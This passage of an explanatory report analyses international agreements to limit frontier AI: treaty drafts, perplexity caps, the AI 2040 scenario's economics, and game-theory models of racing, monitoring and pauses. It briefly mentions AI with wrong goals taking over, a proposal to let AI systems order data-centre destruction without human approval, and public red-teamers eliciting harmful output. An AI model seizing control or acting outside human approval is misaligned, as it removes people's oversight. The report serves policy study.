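| Chip production | No limit | Built-in controls, no limit on quantity | Tracking, with an optional yearly cap |
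| Data centres | Reports on large concentrations of chips | Remote permission for large clusters | Declared sites for clusters above 16 H100s |
| Research | No limit | No general limit | Restrictions on general AI methods and better chips |
| Robots | No limit on numbers | Safety approval for some, no limit on numbers | No limit |
| Energy and factories other than chip plants | No limit | No limit | No limit |

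### Limits that companies would agree among themselves

A compute cap limits the computing power used to build a model, and only indirectly limits what the model can do. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested measuring the model instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

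Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would give 1, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Such a limit is attractive because it accounts for better algorithms. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would gain a great deal of room under a FLOP threshold but none under a perplexity limit.

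But perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. A company could game a limit, for instance by making a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text while keeping the skills it sells. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This second weakness is especially serious for industry, because a robot can get better at fitting a gearbox through practice and reward without its model getting any better at predicting text.

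OpenAI's plan is a proposal among companies, not a treaty, so a company could leave without breaking international law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Even if every company complied, a ceiling set above human ability would leave room for an industrial explosion. Binder's calculation assumes only that AI and robots can do the work people do now as well as people do.

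### When an agreement should end

Most proposals for a limit on AI envisage lifting it one day, but few of them explain how governments would decide that the day had come. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft, assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed it, and compares conditions for relaxing it. The table gives Finke's judgements on whether each condition would track the real danger, whether the parties could tell when they had met it, how much freedom it would leave them, and how well it has worked in earlier treaties. (Finke gives no score for the first two where the parties would choose a condition later.)

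| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
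| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A condition chosen later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty. By those criteria, progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's readiness for powerful AI, looks best, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, but a government might worry about unemployment while the council worried about extinction. A test that a model must pass would be more definite, but a model might pass and later prove vulnerable. One team paid testers to try to make its model produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the team opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

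An absence of incidents would be easier to verify but also easier to manipulate, because anyone who wanted to keep the agreement in force could cause an incident. It is also weak evidence about models that nobody has yet been allowed to build.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. So that governments feel able to join, Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and a state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making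 equipment before it leaves, because they see a departing state as the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent.

A known end date could undo much of the delay. Finke points out that companies that expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for what comes next. If the agreement limited training but not chip production, and chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, yearly sales after five years would be almost 100 times what they were at the start. Sales would probably grow more slowly without new frontier models to train, but developers could still end the pause with far more compute than they had when it began.

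### What would happen to robots and factories

None of the three treaty drafts caps the number of robots or ordinary factories, or the supply of energy. Scher and colleagues expressly allow research on industrial automation, and encourage work on robots for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general AI. A member state could build ten million robots, control them with a model trained before the agreement, and break no rule if it registered the chips. The clause on military force would not apply either, because it covers only attempts to build superintelligence.

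Aguirre's proposal comes nearest to regulating robots. Its rules become stricter as an AI system becomes more autonomous, general and intelligent. A robot that works alone at one narrow job, below the level of a human expert, would need at most a safety case (a documented argument that it is safe enough) before use. If it did the job as well as an expert, it would also need independent audits. If a robot could learn almost any factory job to expert level, its developer would need approval even to train it. But if Forethought is right that specialised machines will replace humanoids, most robots would face the lighter rules, unless one general model controlled them all.

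The speed limit would not slow industrial expansion much. Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, which Binder uses for robots, is about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, a single system running at Aguirre's limit could control about 100,000 robots, and a company could run several separate systems.

The drafts could still slow industry indirectly, most obviously by leaving robots with less capable AI. Under the MIRI draft, a company training an existing model to do factory work could use up to 10^23 FLOP per run, roughly what 1,000 H100s can perform in a day. Nobody knows whether that is enough. The draft does not settle whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit, although inspectors could refuse to approve a second run. The technical body could also exempt uses that its director-general considers safe, unless a council member vetoed the exemption.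 The draft mentions self-driving vehicles as an example of such a use, and factory robots would be an obvious candidate for another.

Existing models may go further than a treaty's supporters would like, or further than its critics fear. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as guessing that models of GPT-4's generation, with more refinement, could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". For Aguirre this is a reason to accept a cap, because people would give up little by stopping there. But if Webb is right, the cap would also do little to restrain industry. (Webb was talking about economic growth in general and not about robots, so this is only a hint.)

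The rules on chip clusters would cover some factories, largely unintentionally. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips in one place with more capacity than 16 H100s, whatever the owner uses them for. Binder's central estimate is that 16 AI chips can do the work of about 260 people, so a large automated plant that kept its computing on site would probably exceed that threshold. It would have to register, accept inspectors, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body could also tell a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places, in which case factories would have to control their robots from distant data centres. These rules wouldn't limit how many robots a country can have, but inspections would slow growth somewhat if they delayed finished plants. Negotiators who noticed the problem would probably write an exemption.

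A ban on large training runs would also remove a reason to buy chips, but the effect on sales might be brief. Suppose training takes half of all new chips and the ban ends that demand overnight. If demand for inference still grew 2.5-fold a year, total sales would return to their old level in about nine months. The drop would last longer if investors had been paying mainly for the prospect of better models. Aguirre expects smaller models to need huge amounts of specialised hardware even under a cap.

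The MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production, combined with its limits on research, would slow industry more than any other measure in these texts. Freezing the number of chips does little while algorithms keep improving, and this agreement could restrict both chips and algorithms. But its exemption for research on particular applications would weaken the combination. If engineers halved the computing that a welding robot needs, which the agreement would allow, the same chips could run twice as many robots.

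## A worked scenario: industrial growth under the AI 2040 agreement

*AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the American research group AI Futures Project, would limit robots and factories as well as AI. It follows the world year by year under an agreement to hold back superintelligence, and is the most detailed public attempt to trace what would happen to an economy under such an agreement. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, yet American output nearly doubles every year for most of the 2030s.

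Thomas Larsen led the project, and the five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. They recommend a policy they call Plan A, though they think the future it describes is unlikely. They intend its consequences as predictions, so the growth figures are forecasts of what would happen if the plan were adopted.

The AI 2040 agreement is presented as a story because its writers think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Writing a story is a reasonable way to check whether a plan is consistent. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who works at an AI company, reports that the writers often gave up ideas they liked because those ideas contradicted another part of the story. But a consistent story can still be very improbable, and writing it does not reveal how improbable. Krier complains that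 so much detail can create a false sense of coherence.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028. In 2029 the president proposes international cooperation and China accepts, because its leaders fear job losses, unrest and AI that nobody controls. They also fear what the United States might do to China if it built superintelligence first.

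The first year's measures are crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and all new training runs stop, though existing models keep running. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the agreement, and each of the two main parties is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

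Training resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all AI research public, including companies' training methods, though customers' use of the models stays private. Outsiders can then warn about dangerous work. Companies also have less reason to race, because none can keep a better algorithm to itself. Dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders.

Under the AI 2040 agreement, regulators hold back new algorithms and let developers improve their models mainly by using more compute. The plan's rationale is that nobody can recall a leaked algorithm, but a government can switch off a data centre. This may be the plan's most important choice for industry, because improving AI this way requires an enormous number of chips, along with factories to make them and power plants to run them.

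The table gives the main steps, most of them from Hamamoto's summary.

| Year | AI and the agreement | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree, and new training stops | |
| 2030 | Training resumes in public view | |
| 2032 | | Output grows about 50%, and AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value |
| 2033 | | Growth passes 80% a year and stays there until 2039 |
| 2034 | Each side can destroy the other's new compute | The world has 60 billion H100-equivalents |
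| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and its capabilities stop increasing | AI and robots do about 85% of all work by value |
| 2040 | A careful advance to superintelligence begins | World output is about 200 times what it was in 2030 |

During the pause that begins in 2035, the expert-level AI systems work on how to make AI trustworthy, and regulators let capabilities rise again only when satisfied with the answer.

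### How the economy grows under a cap

The agreement confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, where other countries can inspect it. Production of robots and AI chips may grow no more than fourfold a year, and firms buy and sell permits within that limit. The cap partly answers Binder's point that a country which holds back alone will fall behind. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives an example of falling behind in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the United States grew 150% a year and China 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years.

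In 2032 the cap allows the United States 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. Binder's robot body costs $30,000. If the scenario's robots cost a similar amount, a permit costs several times as much as the robot itself, so the cap must be holding back a lot of demand.

Yet growth of 80% a year matches Binder's emergency-hours rate of 0.59, which assumes today's methods and full reinvestment. The economy in *AI 2040* grows that fast despite a cap and generous payments to its citizens. With ordinary consumption, Binder's model gives a rate of 0.32, or 25-fold growth in a decade. The 200-fold figure comes from a footnote that a reader quoted under the scenario's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026). According to the same footnote, output would have grown even more without the limits. *AI 2040* must therefore assume much better production methods than today's.

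The agreement's effect is easier to see in compute, because there is a current trend to compare it with. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, quotes the scenario's supplement on compute. The world's stock grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. The table compares Davidson's totals with those for a stock that triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025.

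| Growth in AI compute since the start of 2030 | By 2033 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Under the agreement | about 100-fold | about 10,000-fold |
| Tripling every year | 27-fold | about 59,000-fold |

So in its first years the agreement permits faster growth in compute than the world had in 2025. It becomes a real brake only after 2033, and in 2040 the stock is still about a sixth of what steady tripling would have produced. (Tripling might not have lasted, in which case the brake is weaker still.)

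The number of robots looks optimistic for 2032. Even if humanoid production started at Denain and Rivière's upper figure of 10 million in 2030 and doubled every year, the world would have made 70 million by the end of 2032, fewer than the scenario allows the United States alone. To reach the scenario's number comfortably, production would have to quadruple each year, which the cap permits. Other types of robot might make up some of the difference.

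The income figures are harder to accept. The American government pays out most of the permit fees as a dividend to every adult, which starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 2035 dividend would cost $270 trillion. American output was about $30 trillion in 2025. If it grew 3% a year until 2031 and then at the scenario's rates, it would be a little over $310 trillion in 2035, and the dividend would take more than four-fifths of it. An economy could not pay out that much and keep growing at 80% unless people reinvested most of what they received. The authors expect most goods to become extremely cheap, so the two figures may rest on different ways of adjusting for prices. (Alexander gives $1.6 million for the same year, which would be more than the entire output.)

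In the scenario, paid work largely disappears. Hamamoto reports that the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, while accounts from July 2026 put it at 8% by 2036 or 2037. The text has been revised repeatedly, so no single number in it is very reliable.

In *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's list of open questions from the day after the release, Larsen calls the economic model "relatively scrappy" and says the team are not economists. Larsen also admits that the cap on robots lacks a unit. A regulator can compare chips by their operations per second, but there is no natural measure of what a robot can do. If each permit covered one robot, firms would presumably build bigger and faster ones, and output could grow well beyond what the cap was meant to allow.

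### Growth makes the agreement harder to enforce

By 2034 the agreement relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China each put their new data centres where the other can easily reach them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. A country that secretly resumed forbidden research would expect to lose all the compute it had built since the deal.

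Davidson, who is broadly sympathetic to the plan, thinks the growth it allows would undermine this threat. The world would accumulate chips that could make a race to superintelligence very fast if the agreement broke down. He also expects a growing stock of published algorithms that regulators have banned, which a country that broke the rules could use immediately.

Davidson starts from an estimate that ten times as much compute makes an AI-driven burst of AI research go about five times as fast. He calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, the burst would be 25 times as fast as one in 2030. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, so research that would take a year in the 2030 burst would take less than a day. Larsen's list gives a central estimate of six for the same effect, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, that range shortens a year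 to between two hours and two and a half days. These are extrapolations, since nobody has evidence about increases that large. But even the slowest leaves a very short response window, the time a state has to act after a rival's breakout before the rival's gain is decisive.

Detection and the decision to attack would each have to happen within hours. Davidson doubts that a government would attack at all. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. The agreement depends on the injured side attacking even though it would lose its own data centres in return, and just after it had learned that its rival was ahead.

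A strike would also do more economic damage every year. It would have to destroy chip plants and robots too, or the offender could quickly rebuild, which is why they are located in zones the rival can reach. By 2035, AI and robots do most of the work in the economy. A president who carried out the threat then would destroy most of the country's income to punish a violation that voters might not understand. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to it.

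AI 2040 treats secret projects as a smaller concern, in part because growth in legal compute would make a hidden stock relatively less important. The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader of Larsen's list, estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could hide if it began a year before the deal. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.5% of the world's compute in 2029, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them. If the hidden stock didn't grow, it would equal one part in 40,000 of the legal stock by 2034. Alexander reports that the scenario's team calculated a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

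The same reader objects that 1.5 million such chips might match at least as many human brains, which is plenty of researchers. Larsen's team replies that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not, so they limit algorithms and expand compute. The reader then asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms, which this reply doesn't answer.

Davidson would instead start by banning new compute and chip plants and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. Larsen's team takes the idea seriously and thinks limits on compute might be easier to enforce than its own scheme. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant guessed that heavy limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

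Industry would grow much more slowly under that version, unless better algorithms made up for the missing chips. Governments would also collect far less in permit fees, so they could not pay the dividend that is supposed to keep voters content after most jobs are gone.

### Krier's doubts about the economics

Krier does not expect real growth of 50% in 2032. He objects that the model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and properly integrated into firms, and then to machines that reproduce the whole stock of capital. Each assumption is disputed, and Krier compares stacking them to "a highly leveraged bet" because the plan's drastic measures depend on all of them.

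The authors reply that they have published long arguments for fast growth and that Krier engages with none of them. In the discussion below their reply, they suggest the real disagreement is about whether AI will ever be able to fully automate the supply of robots and chips. One commenter objects that a person can expect superintelligence and still doubt it would spread through the economy so fast.

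Krier has a good case on the dates. The robot figures already require production to grow about as fast as the cap allows, and ordinary delays over liability, planning permission or training could easily move the 50% year from 2032 to the late 2030s. But such a delay would not show that the agreement restrains industry, because if capable robots arrived in 2037, the same permits would let output grow just as fast from then on, and superintelligence would follow early in the boom. Krier's objection gives more reason to doubt the plan's benefits than its side effects.

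He also dislikes the power it would give to governments, which would cap production and collect the fees. The authors answer that tradable permits are about the most market-based way to limit anything, and that publishing research would take power away from governments and companies by letting everyone see what they were doing. They concede that Plan A would involve the state in AI more than it is now. The fees may be the bigger issue for industrial growth, because a government that depends on revenue from permits has a reason to sell more of them.

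### How much would have to go right

Larsen's team doesn't claim that Plan A is likely. In estimates Hamamoto collected, five of the six authors put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%. They considered an unrestrained race the most likely course, at 25% to 50%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers will adopt the plan.

One would expect low odds for a plan with so many parts. Suppose it needs five things: an American offer, Chinese acceptance, working inspections, rules that regulators can apply, and enough political support to last until 2040. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8%. They aren't independent, though, because an event frightening enough to prompt the American offer would probably make the other four more likely too.

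Even if governments tried the plan, it might gain them less than ten years. In a supplement comparing the options, co-author Eli Lifland estimates the median time between AI that can automate programming and AI capable of taking over the world. His estimate is about one year in a race and about six under Plan A if countries attempt it from early 2029, a gain of roughly five years. He also puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals at 72% under Plan A and 25% under a race, though he says he is very unsure of the exact numbers.

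Agreements also break down over time. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He sees this as a reason to hurry, because a pause that goes on too long may collapse before anyone has made use of it. Larsen lists the failure rate of past agreements among the questions that need more serious work. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapse each year would have a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. At 10% a year, the chance would be 31%. If Davidson is right that the gains from cheating grow with the stock of compute, the risk of collapse would also change over time.

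Countries other than the two leaders might not stay content with the agreement either. In 2035, when each American adult receives about $1 million, the average dividend abroad is $9,000. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't defend it as fair. According to figures Davidson cites, those countries hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040, so they would be in a good position to ask for more.

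The bargain between the United States and China may be the hardest part. The plan gives China access to the best algorithms and time to catch up, and *AI 2040* argues that China would accept because it is losing the present race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. In Davidson's figures, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, so the American lead shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Yet an agreement that preserved the ten-to-one lead would look to Beijing, as Friedman puts it, like "technologically enforced containment".

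## Game models: when rival states would sign an agreement and keep it

The United States and China could each have good reason to want an agreement but a stronger reason to break it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make that problem precise. Its models rely on assumptions about how much each government values each outcome, so they can't predict what either government will do, but they do show which of those values matter most.

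### When racing is the best reply

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University. Each number is a state's payoff from its own choice (row), given its rival's choice (column).

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2.5 | 0.6 |
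| Race | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 3.2 from racing and 2.5 from restraint. If its rival races, it gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from restraint. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each, though both would get 2.5 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the name to AI.

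A state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. The two states share control equally unless one races alone and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if neither state races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing reduces a state's payoff by 0.8 and restraint reduces it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the state that races.

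Small changes to the assumptions produce a different game. If racing alone carried a 35% risk of catastrophe, its payoff would be 2.45, and neither state would want to cheat on a rival that kept its word. Each would still race if it expected the other to, so an agreement would depend on trust. If the risk were above 70% whether one state raced or both, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper, contrasts this with the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Both claims can hold in the same model, because the result depends on how dangerous leaders believe racing to be.

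Whether rival states would keep an agreement also depends on how much they value winning the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the race with China is worth running. Gan's payoffs set the value of control at 4, and cheating stops being attractive if that value falls below 2.

Otherwise, restraint lasts only if a cheater risks losing what it hopes to gain. Suppose a cheater caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing too. Cheating then yields less than 2.5 on average if the chance of being caught in time is above 32% (0.7/2.2). When the states play the game repeatedly and one violation ends cooperation for good, restraint lasts if each state values the next round at least 32% as much as the present one. But a state that gains a decisive lead in AI may never face another round, so long-term reputation is a weaker safeguard here than in trade.

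### More rivals, more enmity, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up when there is no agreement. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

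Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth e × s. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with both the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as μ increases, because a large μ means that skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does. Putting μ = 1 into the formulas for all three levels of information gives these risks of disaster:

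| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When all capabilities are public, for example, a leader with a close rival knows it has to take risks to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

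The model contains no treaty, and its teams choose precautions, not how fast to build factories, but it still suggests that half-measures are risky. The rules in *AI 2040* that make research public would create more competitors, and they would know more about one another. This might do no harm if regulators could hold all of them back, but if the limits failed, the resulting race could be more dangerous than the one the agreement had stopped.

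### Treaties that enforce themselves

Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that treaties have to be self-enforcing, because nobody can force a great power to keep one. In Gan's summary, environmental treaties work when their terms give states their own reasons to take part and to comply.

Gan's payoffs give states a strong reason to join an agreement, since mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, but not to comply with it, since a state gains 0.7 by cheating on a rival that restrains itself. A penalty that lowers the cheater's payoff by at least 0.7 would remove that incentive, provided the other members would actually impose it. The MIRI draft's ban on selling AI chips to states outside the agreement partly meets these conditions. It would hurt outsiders a lot, and members have a reason to keep it up because the chips could be used against them. A penalty that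 mainly hurts the states imposing it is much less credible.

### What Gan's model requires of a pause

Gan applies both tests to a pause in frontier AI development, taking several inputs from AI Futures Project's work on *AI 2040*. The leading country stops improving its AI, and so does a follower six months behind. The follower may later resume in secret, in which case its progress each month is:

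progress = own research + 0.106 × gap to the leader

The last term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. But as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, so the leader could pause alone for at most 12 months without being overtaken.

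Under an agreement, those 12 months are the leader's response window. Inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance in 12 months requires m to be at least 0.032, or about one discovery every 31 months. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27 × m. Since a state gains 1.5 from cooperation, it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter a breakout reduces each state's payoff by no more than that state gains from cooperating.

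With a 32% chance of detection, about two in three breakouts would succeed. The agreement holds only because attempting a breakout is, on average, no better than complying, and few governments would stake their security on that. To catch nine breakouts in ten, inspectors would need a detection rate of 0.19, which would cost each state 5.2, more than three times its gain. At the highest cost either state would accept, inspectors would have a 49% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months.

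Even when both tests are passed, the agreement may not survive. If each state expects the other to race, racing remains the best reply.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, the gap between the countries stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats after two years starts just as far behind as one that cheats on the first day, but it can do its own research four times as fast.

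| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more monitoring. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, the states would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for that monitoring. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but each state would have to spend 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5.

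A fixed inspection standard fails for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which is fast enough on the first day. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before that.

The last month in which cooperation is possible moves a good deal with the inputs.

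| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts long enough. Gan's pause is 36 months long, and a state that started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the pause ended on schedule.

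Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. The follower normally learns to make AI safe at half the leader's speed. If the treaty requires it to match the leader and inspectors can verify this, Gan calculates that the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying the same proportion to the 10% risk in the payoffs lowers it to 6.8% and raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each state will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The requirement remains worthwhile as long as verifying it raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

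Gan's rate of compute growth, fourfold a year, is higher than the tripling that Epoch AI estimated for 2025 and much higher than the growth in *AI 2040* after 2033, which is at most twofold a year. If compute doubled each year and nothing else in Gan's equation changed, the window would reach 6.89 months at about month 42. That is much later than month 18.9, but still short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*.

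### How much rests on assumed payoffs

The direction of the result doesn't depend on the payoffs, because a cheater can catch up faster later on if compute accumulates while capabilities stand still. The window's length depends on the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are judgements by AI Futures Project, not measurements. The 81% share for diffusion is the value that makes those two numbers consistent.

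The 32% chance of detection, the 6.89-month threshold and every date in the list of changes also depend on the payoffs and the price of monitoring. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The dates are fragile even within the paper. Its own simulation gives a race an 80% risk of catastrophe and a kept 36-month pause a 2.3% risk, compared with 40% and 10% in the payoff table. At the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable once safety research has made a race survivable enough, but cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is less dangerous and a race carries a 28% risk, the states gain too little from cooperating to make it worthwhile beyond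 the first few days.

So an agreement can fail because its parties are too frightened or not frightened enough. More alarm about AI won't necessarily make a treaty stable by itself.

In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. If the leader waits out the whole pause and then restarts, it still reaches AI better than top human experts at month 39.6, before the follower does. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres. Otherwise, the timing of a Chinese breakout matters much less than these dates suggest.

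### What freezing the compute buildout would do

Gan's pause stops research but lets companies keep buying chips. The paper doesn't model an agreement that also stops the buildout, so what follows is an inference from its equation, assuming that both countries freeze their stocks of compute in a certain month and everything else stays the same.

| Freeze begins | Window if the cheater also resumes building | Window if its compute stays frozen |
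|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 months | about 15 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | about 10 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | about 6.6 months |

The window stops shrinking once the freeze begins. If the freeze began at the start, a cheater in the fifth year would need as long to catch up as one in the first week, so the limit at month 18.9 would disappear. A freeze at month 24 would come too late, because the window would already be below 6.89 months. A cheater that resumed building data centres might also be exposed by the construction, even if it hid its research.

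A freeze would still have to come with limits on research, as in the MIRI draft, because better algorithms would shorten the window much as extra chips do.

The larger difficulty is that a freeze on chips would slow industrial growth as well as AI research, and states might value that growth highly. In Gan's payoffs, if the freeze reduced the value of mutual restraint by more than about 0.24, a sixth of what each state gains from that restraint, cooperation would be impossible even with a 12-month window. The freeze that would make an agreement last could therefore keep states from signing it. It is hard to judge whether this would happen without knowing roughly how much governments value a few years of very fast growth.

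The window would shrink less under a limit on factories and robots themselves. It shrinks under a training pause because a state builds up capacity that it has promised not to use. A treaty that limits the capacity leaves no such reserve. In Binder's two-country example, a cheater that returned to full reinvestment in the treaty's fifth year would pull ahead no faster than one that did so in the first. It would also have to build an enormous number of factories to pull ahead.

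### Second place and trade pressure

Freezing the stock of compute would also freeze the American lead, which is ten to one before the deal in *AI 2040*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Writing in October, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, they propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade if a mutual deal requires it.

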